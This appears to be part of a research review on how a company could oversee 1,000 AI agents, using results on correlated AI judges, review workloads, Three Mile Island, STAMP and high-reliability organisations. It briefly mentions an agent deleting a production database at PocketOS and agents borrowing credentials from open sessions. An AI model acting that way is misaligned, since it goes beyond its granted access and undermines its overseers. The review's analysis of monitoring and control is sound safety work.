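Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In about half of the errors on those items, a model reported a contradiction where there was none.

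As a panel grows, the number of independent votes it is equivalent to levels off at 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between its members' errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 models was equivalent to only about two independent votes on right-or-wrong errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 on two datasets with human reference labels and 0.71 on one labelled by GPT-4, which limit a panel to the equivalent of about 2 and 1.4 votes.

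Using models from different families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed every individual judge. All four studies used labelling or scoring tasks, so the correlations could be higher or lower for judges who review agents' actions. The company should at least not count each reviewer, human or artificial, as an independent check.

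### Coordination against local adaptation

Some decisions are good only if they fit what other teams decide. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, show that the centre is not always the best place to make such decisions, and that a greater need for fit does not always strengthen the case for making them there. Kellogg Insight's plain-language account of their work, also titled *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), opens with the American dispute over whether the intelligence agencies needed a single director after the attacks of September 2001.

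In the model, an organisation has two divisions, and each has an ideal decision θ that suits its local conditions. If the divisions choose d₁ and d₂, the first one loses

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

and the second has a matching loss. The first term is the cost of adapting badly to local conditions. The second is the cost of failing to coordinate, and δ is the importance of coordination relative to adaptation.

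Suppose two of the company's teams each choose how long an agent may stay logged in to a shared database. The first prefers 10 minutes more than the company's usual time, and the second prefers the usual time. If δ = 1, their combined loss is 200 when each team chooses its preferred time and 50 when both allow 5 extra minutes. A fully informed headquarters would choose 6 extra minutes for the first team and 4 for the second, reducing the loss to 40.

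But only the teams know their own ideals, so headquarters has to ask them. The first team expects a compromise, so it has a reason to exaggerate. If it cares only about its own results, it wants headquarters to believe its ideal is 15 extra minutes when it is actually 10. Headquarters knows this and discounts what it hears. Alonso and colleagues show that only vague reports remain believable, such as "somewhat longer" or "much longer", and that these reports get vaguer the further a team's ideal is from the usual time.

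The teams could instead talk to each other and then decide separately. They exaggerate more to each other than to headquarters, because headquarters cares about both of them. But this difference shrinks as coordination becomes more important, because the teams exaggerate more to headquarters when they expect it to force a tighter compromise, and less to each other when each is more willing to adjust to what the other says.

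If managers give 60% of the weight to their own team's results and 40% to the other team's, they would like to exaggerate to headquarters by 12.5% when δ is 1 and by 19% when δ is 10. Over the same range, the amount they would like to exaggerate to each other falls from 26% to 21%.

Alonso and colleagues prove that decentralisation is better than centralisation, however much coordination matters (short of infinitely), if managers give their own division more than 1/2 but less than 17/28 of the weight. At the upper limit, they weight their own division about one and a half times as heavily as the other. Decentralisation is also better when managers are more biased than this, if coordination matters little. Centralisation is better when coordination matters enough and managers are biased enough.

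The better arrangement is often only slightly better. For managers with a 60% weight and δ = 1, the model's formulas give an expected loss that exceeds the fully informed ideal by 4.9% under decentralisation and 5.4% under centralisation. With δ = 10 the difference almost disappears. For managers who care only about their own division and δ = 1, the figures are 25% and 15%, so centralisation is clearly better. In these examples the managers' incentives matter far more than who holds the right to decide, so the company might gain more from rewarding teams for one another's results than from changing who decides.

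Two business cases fit this conclusion. Before 1918, General Motors paid its division managers a share of their own division's profits, which could lead them to act against the corporation's interests. It later used committees to exchange information and based bonuses partly on the whole company's profit. In the 1990s, BP split its oil and gas exploration business into almost fifty units, put the unit heads into peer groups, and began to reward them for helping other units. Alonso and colleagues call this evidence informal and know of no econometric study that tests their predictions.

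The result is weaker if one division decides first and the other has to adjust, which may be the more realistic case for teams whose agents work at different speeds. With any fixed bias, centralisation is then better once coordination matters enough, although decentralisation is still better if the bias is small enough. The model also assumes that managers know their own conditions perfectly and that talking takes no time. A team that doesn't understand its agents may mislead headquarters unintentionally, which a bonus scheme can't fix.

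### When there are too many decisions to review

If each of the company's 1,000 agents takes 100 actions an hour and refers 1% of them to a person, people must review 1,000 actions an hour. At two minutes per review, one person can do 30 an hour, so the company needs about 33 reviewers working at any time without breaks. To cover all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40, it would need about 140 employees. Requiring a second approval for everything the first reviewer passes would nearly double these numbers if most of the actions are good.

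It could not have ten people check every action, because they would stop about 18,000 good actions an hour. Resolving those stops at two minutes each would take about 600 more people.

The agents also have to refer the right 1% of actions. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the agents take 100 bad actions an hour. If they refer 90 of those and two independent reviewers must both approve each one, about eight of the 90 get through, along with the ten that were never referred. At that point, better agents or a better filter would help more than a third reviewer.

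Reviews can also create more reviews. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, model a headquarters that takes orders from above and requests for decisions from the field. The busier it is, the larger the share of its commands that are wrong. The share follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. Each wrong command causes trouble in the field, which sends back K new requests. When the flow is steady,

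total decisions = new orders ÷ (1 − K × share of wrong decisions)

Suppose the company's 1,000 reviews an hour are all new work, and each wrong verdict leads to two further reviews. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, the total is about 1,111 reviews an hour, and the company needs 37 reviewers instead of 33. If the extra work makes reviewers hurry and 25% of verdicts are wrong, the total is 2,000 and the company needs 67 reviewers. At 50%, the workload grows without limit. If each wrong verdict leads to less than one further review on average, the workload cannot grow without limit, but the share of wrong verdicts can still rise sharply.

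Hubbard and colleagues then simulated a larger hierarchy with four units at the bottom. Overloaded units passed errors down to their subordinates and requests for clarification up to their superiors. The superiors also became overloaded and made more mistakes in their orders to other units, so trouble in one branch spread to the rest. As the load increased, decision quality stayed nearly constant and then collapsed. A manager watching only the error rate might therefore see little wrong until very late, though in several runs other symptoms appeared well before the collapse. Replacing the middle level with a broker that sent work to less burdened units let the organisation carry a heavier load, but it still eventually collapsed.

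Most of their suggested remedies reduce the demands on the centre. Superiors can set goals and leave the methods to subordinates, ignore minor requests, and replace "command-by-permission" with "command-by-negation", under which a subordinate goes ahead unless told not to. If an overloaded superior ignores a request, the work stops under command-by-permission but continues under command-by-negation.

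Hubbard and colleagues prefer command-by-negation because a military unit that waits may miss an opportunity or fail to block a threat. It is riskier for agents that nobody fully understands, since the company would lose its oversight when the office was busiest. Command-by-negation suits work that can be undone, as does Aghion and Tirole's compromise, in which the superior evaluates a project only after it has started.

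They also advise organisations to minimise coordination, whereas Alonso and colleagues rely on managers talking to each other. The advice differs because talking adds to the workload in the first model but not in the second. Hubbard and colleagues stress that their model is a simple one, meant to suggest ideas for testing, not to make recommendations. They add that conclusive evidence of a trade-off between speed and accuracy is scarce for complex team decisions. The model plausibly explains how overload could spread, but the company can't use it to work out how many requests its own office could handle.

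### Who answers for the outcome

When people and programs share in a decision, it may be unclear who should answer for the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which, beyond a certain level of AI autonomy, no acceptable division of responsibility among individuals exists. They require that:

- nobody bears responsibility without having helped to cause the outcome
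- nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen it
- at least one participant has a share that is not negligible
- the shares add up to 100%

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another. In the hospital example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which makes a recommendation to a physician. The physician's updates then go back to the diagnostic program. An agent's autonomy is measured by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.9 give an autonomy of 0.72.

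Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that if every AI agent in the loop has an autonomy of at least 0.72, no participant can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Three participants can then bear at most 84% of the responsibility between them, and nobody can take the other 16%. With n participants, the shares cannot reach 100% once the lowest autonomy among the AI agents exceeds

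1 − 1/n

This threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. If the programs never react to people's responses, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the programs are.

The argument needs three further assumptions:

- each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would want and a policy of its own
- a participant can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they help to cause it
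- the feedback in the loop dies down and settles on a single result

In the illustrations, which use made-up numbers, the hospital's autonomy of 0.175 is far below the threshold of 0.67, and a trading firm's 0.62 is just below it. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random groups of people and agents, and all of them behaved as the theorem predicts. This result was almost guaranteed, because the program classified the groups with the theorem's own formulas. They describe the test as a check of internal consistency, not as evidence about real systems.

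The limit on foresight is the weakest step in the proof, because it doesn't account for how common an outcome is. If a trading loop ends the day with a small loss on 19 days out of 20, everyone involved can foresee a small loss with 95% confidence, even if they don't understand the programs' reasoning at all. The proof also assumes that people outside the loop have no effect on its joint outcome. That seems wrong if an executive outside the loop sets the programs' targets, and such an executive is often the person a court or a board would want to question.

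The requirement about foresight is also stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. Someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's head has a one-in-six chance of killing them, but few people would call the player only one-sixth responsible for the death. The theorem also allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. In a loop of one physician and two programs with an autonomy of 0.6, the shares can add up to 100%, but the physician can bear at most 40% and the programs must take the rest. A hospital could hardly accept that, since a program can't pay compensation or lose a licence.

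Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They add that courts can already hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that cannot be divided. Their most practical advice is to avoid small loops, for instance by preventing agents from adapting to their reviewers' responses while a decision is under way.

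The company could also make the head of the safety office answerable for every failure, even those nobody could have foreseen. This breaks the rule about foresight, but it gives one person a strong reason to find out what the agents are doing and to refuse to run those whose behaviour nobody can predict. It would be reasonable only if the head had the power to refuse.

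## Accident investigations and the case for both central and local control

Accident investigations are full of details that mathematical models of oversight leave out, such as stuck valves, misleading lights and unanswered memos. The best-known argument about central and local control is Perrow's, which grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. He concluded that some systems need both kinds of control at once but probably cannot have them.

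### Four failures in thirteen seconds

The reactor had two loops of water. High-pressure water in the primary loop carried heat from the core to a secondary loop, whose water turned to steam and drove a turbine. *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's 1984 book written for a university course, lists four failures.

The pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had closed the valves on their pipes during maintenance two days earlier, so no water got through. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that could have shown the valves were closed, and nobody found the problem for eight minutes.

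Temperature and pressure in the primary loop rose. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing heat, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should have closed soon afterwards, but it stuck open, and radioactive cooling water drained away. The fourth failure was on the control panel, where a light indicated that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

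All this took thirteen seconds. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow adds that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. The remaining failure was in a newly installed safety device, presumably the light.

The operators then followed their training. As the pressure fell, water in the core began turning to steam, and high-pressure pumps started to inject cold water. The operators were watching a tank called the pressurizer, which normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. The steam absorbs shocks that could otherwise break a pipe, so standard procedure was never to let the tank fill with water. When the reading for the tank rose, the operators took this to mean that there was too much water and cut back the injection. The tank was in fact filling, but the core was losing water through the open valve.

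The leak lasted 140 minutes and released about 32,000 gallons. It ended after someone who had arrived about two hours into the accident realised that the relief valve might be open. By then the hot metal around the fuel had reacted with water and produced hydrogen. The hydrogen later exploded inside the containment building, producing about half the pressure the building was designed to withstand.

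### The warnings that never reached the plant

People well above the control room already knew this could happen. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, traces what became of two warnings. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back water injection. An engineer the manufacturer sent to investigate then wrote a memo recommending a warning to every plant with this equipment.

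His superior circulated the memo. One engineer misunderstood it and replied. The memo then went to the division that dealt with customers. The manager there said he had given it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Months later, a colleague met the manager at the water cooler and asked about the memo. The manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, and the colleague was unsure which problem he meant. No warning had gone out by the time the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

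The other warning came from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that was thinking of buying a similar reactor. He described almost the whole sequence of events in advance, including the operators' mistake. His report reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's regulator, in November 1977, and the manufacturer the following April. The manufacturer replied nine months later that it had considered these matters.

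The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that both the manufacturer and the regulator had disregarded earlier warnings about the need for clear instructions. Its members blamed poor communication, but the manager insisted that the memo had simply been a low priority, and Perrow thinks he was right. Power companies sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and it had no reasonable way to analyse them. If every plant, laboratory and manufacturer had passed on every disturbance, all of them would have been overwhelmed. The loose links between these organisations weakened this warning, but they also protected each organisation from that overload.

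Perrow may be too forgiving here. An engineer had already picked out the danger and proposed a specific response in the memo, so it needed much less filtering than the 2,000 raw reports. The manufacturer lacked someone with a duty to accept or reject the proposal by a set date.

### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow's argument, as he sets it out in *Accidents, Normal*, has four steps:

1. A tightly coupled system needs central decisions, because events move fast and only the top levels have a complete view of the system's state.
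2. An interactively complex system needs local decisions, because only the operators close to small failures can understand how they have combined.
3. It is "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time.
4. Some systems are both tightly coupled and interactively complex, so no way of organising them is fully satisfactory. If they could also cause a catastrophe, society should redesign them, scale them back sharply or abandon them.

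He adds that designers and managers tend to prefer central power, and that the risky systems he studied fairly consistently erred in that direction.

At Three Mile Island, the control room had the most complete information about the plant, but the operators misread it. People higher up understood the situation no better. The manufacturer's own experts at the site found the events mysterious. The governor of Pennsylvania was overseeing the recovery, and his adviser was told that the reaction that produced the hydrogen would not happen. The manufacturer and the regulator did know, as the operators did not, that the same trouble had occurred at another plant. That knowledge would have been valuable before the accident. During the accident, it would have helped only if somebody had recognised which kind of accident this was.

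Central decisions are also not necessarily fast, because the center needs a report before it can give an order. They are fast if somebody makes them in advance and builds them into a machine or a drill. The automatic shutdown and the rule against filling the pressurizer were both decisions of this kind. The shutdown worked, but the rule helped cause the core to melt.

*Book Review* gives a better reason for the first step. In a tightly coupled system, the operators of one part change the tasks of the operators of another, so somebody has to coordinate their actions. Coordination does not require a centre that sees everything, and the model by Alonso and colleagues suggests that a centre is not always the best way to coordinate.

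The company with 1,000 AI agents could easily recreate the problem of the misleading light. If the safety office's dashboard shows an agent as "halted" once the office has sent the command, the office can't tell from the dashboard whether the agent has stopped. A second reading, taken from the database the agent was changing, would help more than a faster dashboard.

**Can operators understand an accident as it happens?** Perrow's 1981 article gives a reason to doubt his second step. He calls normal accidents "incomprehensible when they occur" and observes that operators usually assume something more familiar is happening and act on that assumption.

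*Book Review* describes how an operator gets stuck on a wrong explanation. He adopts it tentatively because he has to do something, then forgets that it was tentative when the first few results fit. When later readings contradict it, he is baffled and doesn't recognize them as evidence that the explanation is false. The newcomer at Three Mile Island had not spent two hours acting on the wrong explanation, which may be why he found the right one. This is a single case, and he may just have been lucky or unusually able. Still, the company could easily copy the arrangement by calling in someone from another team during an incident and showing them the logs before anyone tells them the current explanation.

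A weaker version of the second step still holds. People on the spot can try things and check the equipment itself in ways that people at headquarters can't, such as by lifting the repair tag.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that operators who ignore a procedure sometimes prevent an accident and sometimes cause one, and that the information needed to tell which will happen usually becomes available only afterwards. Operators expected to improvise therefore need to know what is happening elsewhere in the system, unless designers have isolated their part of it.

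Aircraft carriers combine central and local control in one respect, since junior sailors may stop a landing despite the navy's strict chain of command. Leveson and colleagues point out that this right extends only to stopping a landing, which is nearly always safe because a carrier usually has little other traffic around it.

A busy airport is a harder case. Pilots there may also break off a landing, but some who did came too close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor an individual controller had enough information to prevent this. People who can change the take-off procedures or build a new runway have to fix the problem, and pilots can then keep their right to break off a landing. So an organisation can combine central and local control if local people may move the system only towards safety, and the centre has made sure that the move is safe.

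At Three Mile Island, the operators could see no safe move. More water might burst a pipe, and less might melt the core. Authority to stop operations would not have helped, because the operators did harm by cutting back the pumps, which was itself a kind of stopping. Perrow's third step holds for situations like this one, which are a much smaller class than all tightly coupled and complex systems.

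### Redesign or abandon?

Perrow wrote of Three Mile Island that "the system caused the accident, not the operators." *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes this line and contrasts his pessimism with the greater confidence of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who studies the same features of systems. Leveson and her colleagues accept that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, but they dispute his view that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They think he reaches that view because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers.

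They agree with him that redundancy often disappoints. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup for the rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in its booster rocket, but the failure of the first ring led the second to fail too. Confidence in the backup had also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. Dulac and colleagues add the case of an airliner flying from Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off all three oil plugs. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

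But designers have other methods, many of which make a system simpler. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity or separate parts that do not need to affect each other. They can fit an interlock that cuts the power whenever someone opens the door to a high-voltage source, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Some measures, such as lifeboats on a ship, work even if nobody has foreseen the cause of the trouble.

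The charge against Perrow is partly unfair, at least to his later article. *Accidents, Normal* recommends redesigning systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled. One of its examples is that no engineering reason requires pools of spent nuclear fuel to sit on top of power plants. Both sides want looser coupling, and they differ mainly over how much would be lost to achieve it. Perrow expects "massive redesign and accompanying inefficiencies", whereas Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Leveson and colleagues concede that such designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. Perrow mentions that Canada's reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. Engineers cannot settle by themselves how much electricity a country should give up for a more forgiving reactor.

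Decoupling would burden the company less. The company could give each agent its own credentials and keep every key to the production database out of the environment where agents test changes. At PocketOS, that would have prevented the deletion whether or not anyone was watching. Decoupling would also slow some legitimate work, since agents would have to ask for access they now find on their own.

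Leveson and colleagues also argue that accident records do not match Perrow's chart. Perrow places aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining is in a supposedly safer part of the chart but has always been dangerous. However, total accident rates are a weak test of Perrow's theory, because it predicts system accidents, which he says are vastly rarer than ordinary failures of single components. A stronger objection is Perrow's own admission, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were partly from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. To that extent, the chart cannot also be evidence that complexity and coupling cause the accidents.

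Even if Perrow is right about system accidents, the dilemma may account for few of the worst disasters. He concludes that *Challenger*, the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not truly system accidents. Designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. An organisation that worries only about strange interactions could neglect the much more common dangers of hurried maintenance and untrained contractors.

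### Constraints downwards, feedback upwards

Leveson's alternative is a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A favourite example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced a false signal, as engineers knew it would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed although no component had failed. Neither more reliable legs nor a second computer running the same software would have prevented the crash.

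STAMP rests on three ideas. A *safety constraint* is a condition that must always hold, such as "the engines stay on until the craft reaches the surface". A *control structure* is a hierarchy running from legislators and regulators through managers to operators and machines. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and receives feedback about whether they hold. A *process model* is a controller's picture of the system, and accidents often happen when that picture is wrong.

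Each level of the hierarchy can constrain the one below without direct orders, through standards, training, budgets or shared values. Leveson and colleagues draw one hierarchy for developing a system and another for running it, with communication between them. For example, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what maintenance it assumed in its safety analysis, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs in use.

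They cite Conant and Ashby's theorem for the claim that every controller must contain a model, but the theorem proves much less than that. Their practical point doesn't depend on it. At Three Mile Island, the most important constraint was to keep the core covered with water. The indicator light showed that the relief valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed, so the valve was closed in the operators' process model. The operators also had to keep the pressurizer from filling, and they had no good way to tell that this now conflicted with keeping the core covered.

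The contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, which made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven, is an even clearer case of missing feedback. The government had got rid of its water-testing laboratory, and no rule required the private companies that took over the tests to report bacteria to the responsible ministries. The ministries were still at the top of the hierarchy, but as Dulac and colleagues explain, they could no longer oversee the water effectively without those reports.

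Control structures can also decay without anyone noticing. Dulac and colleagues describe how pressure to launch reduced the effort spent on safety before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Such cuts rarely cause an accident straight away, so managers conclude that they did no harm and make more. One remedy is for an outside body to set standards that a manager under pressure cannot relax. In the company, that might mean a team whose agents are behind schedule cannot switch off its own logging.

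STAMP eases Perrow's dilemma by having the centre decide in advance what must never happen, while local people act within those limits and report back. This resembles Fischhoff and Johnson's advice to tell subordinates what to do but not how. But the centre must know which constraints to impose, and in a system accident nobody anticipated the dangerous interaction. Broad constraints such as "keep the core covered" help because they apply whatever the cause. Narrow ones such as "never fill the pressurizer" can become dangerous in circumstances their designers did not imagine, so the centre should also specify which constraint takes priority when two conflict.

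There is little evidence that STAMP reduces accidents. Leveson and colleagues list applications to the space shuttle programme, missile defence, the drug industry and outpatient surgery, which show that people can use the method on real organisations, but they don't compare accident rates with and without it. In one of their simulations of NASA's plans for the Moon and Mars, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because rushed work had to be redone. It also made the design much less safe. Managers found this result persuasive, but it depends on how much rework the model assumes. STAMP's success in explaining past accidents is weak evidence for the theory, because an investigator can describe nearly any of them as a missing constraint.

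### Two accidents that resist simple remedies

Leaving each decision to the people who know that job best can still lead to an accident. In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. In an analysis by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which Dulac and colleagues reproduce, separate groups made decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the running of the vessel. Each decision may have been reasonable given what the group making it knew, but no group could see how its decisions would combine with those of the others.

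Leveson and her colleagues use the case to warn against decentralised decisions in complex systems, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that somebody, at the centre or in one of the groups, had to look for interactions between the decisions. Although the groups were separate, nothing in the analysis suggests that a single head office with the same six sets of reports would have spotted the combination. The accident is also a less clear example of sound decisions combining badly than the Mars lander, because it was partly caused by the crew's failure to shut the doors.

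The company's teams could easily make the same kind of mistake. One team might lengthen its agents' login sessions to avoid interruptions, while another lets its agents borrow credentials from any open session. Each change looks harmless to the team that makes it, and that team's own experts would probably approve it in a review.

The opposite remedy is to put somebody in overall charge and add more checks. On 14 April 1994, two American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The military had a clear chain of command, and a radar plane was in the air to control flights in the area. Perrow discusses the accident in *Accidents, Normal*, drawing on Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire*, but mistakenly places it over northern Iran in 1991.

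By Snook's account, conditions were nearly ideal. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighter pilots challenged the helicopters by radio and flew past once to inspect them before firing. Snook found many small mistakes and false assumptions, and organisations whose ways of working were incompatible.

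In STAMP's terms, the safety constraint is that pilots must always be able to tell whose aircraft they are looking at. Dulac and colleagues stress that many parts of the military have a role in making this possible. A commander can impose the constraint but cannot satisfy it alone. Extra controllers may create a new gap, because two people responsible for the same process can each assume the other is handling it. Leveson and colleagues cite the psychologist Jacques Leplat's suggestion that accidents are most likely in such areas of overlap.

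The authorities responded to the shootdown with hundreds of remedial steps, which Perrow dismisses as largely irrelevant. Whether he is right is hard to establish. He notes that one sortie in over 1,000 had gone wrong. If the true risk was one in 1,000 and the new measures did nothing, the next 1,000 sorties would have had about a 37% chance of passing without another such accident (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That chance would fall to 5% only over about 3,000 sorties. An organisation can therefore go for years after a rare accident without learning whether its reforms worked.

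### The plants where nothing happened

Investigators seldom have a comparison like Davis-Besse, where nearly the same accident happened without serious consequences. According to the President's Commission, the same type of valve stuck open there, and the operators made the same mistake with the injection pumps. But the plant was running at only 9% power, and the leak ended after about 20 minutes instead of 140.

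This comparison weakens the case against the individual operators at Three Mile Island, since another crew had done the same thing. It also suggests that slack made a large difference, because a reactor at low power gives operators more time to recover from a mistake. But the plants differed in both power and the length of the leak, and two cases are not enough to separate the effects. They are even weaker evidence on whether more central or more local control would have been safer.

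Knowing the outcome also changes how investigators see the evidence. *How Complex Systems Fail* calls hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents, because people who know the outcome think that those involved should have seen it coming. Inspectors can show the same bias. Perrow writes that the American workplace safety agency declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a toxic leak. The agency then returned, found "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company.

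Some investigators also have a stake in what they conclude. At a press conference two months after Three Mile Island, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, maintained that a single piece of equipment had failed and that the operators had caused the accident by not following correct procedures. If the company had accepted Perrow's explanation, it would have had to admit that its whole design was at fault.

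Counting near misses can correct part of this bias. After the accidents at Bhopal and in West Virginia, the US government calculated that 17 releases in the United States over 20 years had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. The wind, the warning time or the number of people nearby had prevented a disaster on that scale. The count suggests that many other plants had been relying on luck, whereas someone who studied only Bhopal might have concluded that its management was uniquely bad.

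Perrow's finding that risky systems err towards centralisation needs the same kind of check. If 90% of hazardous plants are centralised and centralisation has no effect on safety, about 90% of the plants that have accidents will still be centralised. To find out whether centralisation affects safety, researchers have to compare plants that had accidents with similar plants that did not, as some have since tried to do with refineries.

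## Field studies of organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran dangerous technology but seldom had serious accidents. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the project because organisational processes seemed to have caused a growing number of catastrophes, such as the one at Bhopal. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. They asked how organisations with many opportunities to fail had managed not to. They reported that the same people could work under central control one hour and local control the next, a finding that bears directly on Perrow's dilemma.

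### What the Berkeley group watched

The group chose to study the American air traffic control system, the Californian power company Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, USS *Enterprise* and USS *Carl Vinson*. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) reports that the group began with the power company's electricity grid and later added its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

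Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe following the two carriers, under four captains in all, from training off California into the South China Sea. They mostly watched, listened and talked to the crew. Roberts explains that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because both assume the researcher already knows roughly what is going on. One of the three tried the scale model the crew use to plan aircraft parking, and jammed its deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard.

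The crew understood their machines well, but Rochlin and colleagues thought that probably no single person in the Navy knew all the tasks involved in flying aircraft from a carrier. An attempt to install a computer system called ZOG on *Carl Vinson* made this clear, because the system needed almost complete information about the ship's operations and nobody had it. Much of the working knowledge was unwritten, and people took it with them when they left. About half the officers left each year, and nearly the whole crew changed every forty months. Chief petty officers, the long-serving senior specialists among the enlisted crew, carried much of the knowledge from ship to ship.

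Nobody on *Carl Vinson*, the newer of the two ships, could recall a reportable incident in its first 70,000 landings. The most detailed figures concern the arresting gear, whose cables catch a landing aircraft. Four engines below the deck control how hard the cables pull, and the crew must set each one for the weight of the incoming aircraft. Setting an engine for too heavy an aircraft can tear out the aircraft's hook, and setting it for too light an aircraft can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. By April 1987 *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew estimated that the whole American fleet had made six or seven errors that serious in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings.

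It is harder to tell from these figures how the crews prevented errors. A ship that averages one serious error per million settings has about a 37% chance of completing a million without one, so the record of *Enterprise* doesn't show that it was safer than other carriers. The Navy kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can tell how many mistakes the crew's checks caught. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities. The carriers' achievement was to do extremely difficult work, with very young crews, far more safely than anyone would have expected.

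### Three patterns of authority

La Porte and Paula Consolini set out the group's main finding in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). Each organisation had a single formal chain of command, but its members moved between three patterns of authority as the work changed.

| | Routine | High tempo | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical situation | Maintenance, paperwork, light traffic | Aircraft landing one after another, a traffic rush | A fire on the flight deck |
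| Who decides | Superiors, following written procedures | Whoever has the skill and is closest to the problem | People in roles they have rehearsed |
| Importance of rank | High | Low, as rank gives way to expertise | Set in advance by the drill |

On an aircraft carrier, officers from the squadrons, maintenance, fuel and weapons argue out the next day's flight plan in person and by phone. A superior settles the argument by direct order only if they reach an impasse. During each landing, several people make different decisions within about a minute. As the aircraft approaches, staff in the tower identify its type and weight and call out the setting for the arresting gear. Four teams in separate compartments each set one engine by hand, and people in two other places repeat the settings aloud. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening, ready to react to anything outside the routine.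 The landing signal officer, a pilot standing beside the runway, judges the approach by eye and can wave the aircraft off. A sailor who sees a loose tool on the runway can also stop the landing. The captain outranks all of them but normally takes no part in these decisions.

La Porte and Consolini describe a similar change in air traffic control. In quiet hours, each controller looks after one sector of airspace under standard rules, and a supervisor assigns the positions. When a rush begins, colleagues gather behind the busiest controller, watch the screen for conflicts and make suggestions. The supervisor can find more help or split the sector in two, but the controller, who has the traffic in mind, still instructs the pilots. Controllers of neighbouring sectors agree with each other when to hand over each aircraft. When the rush ends, the helpers leave and the supervisor's rank matters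 again.

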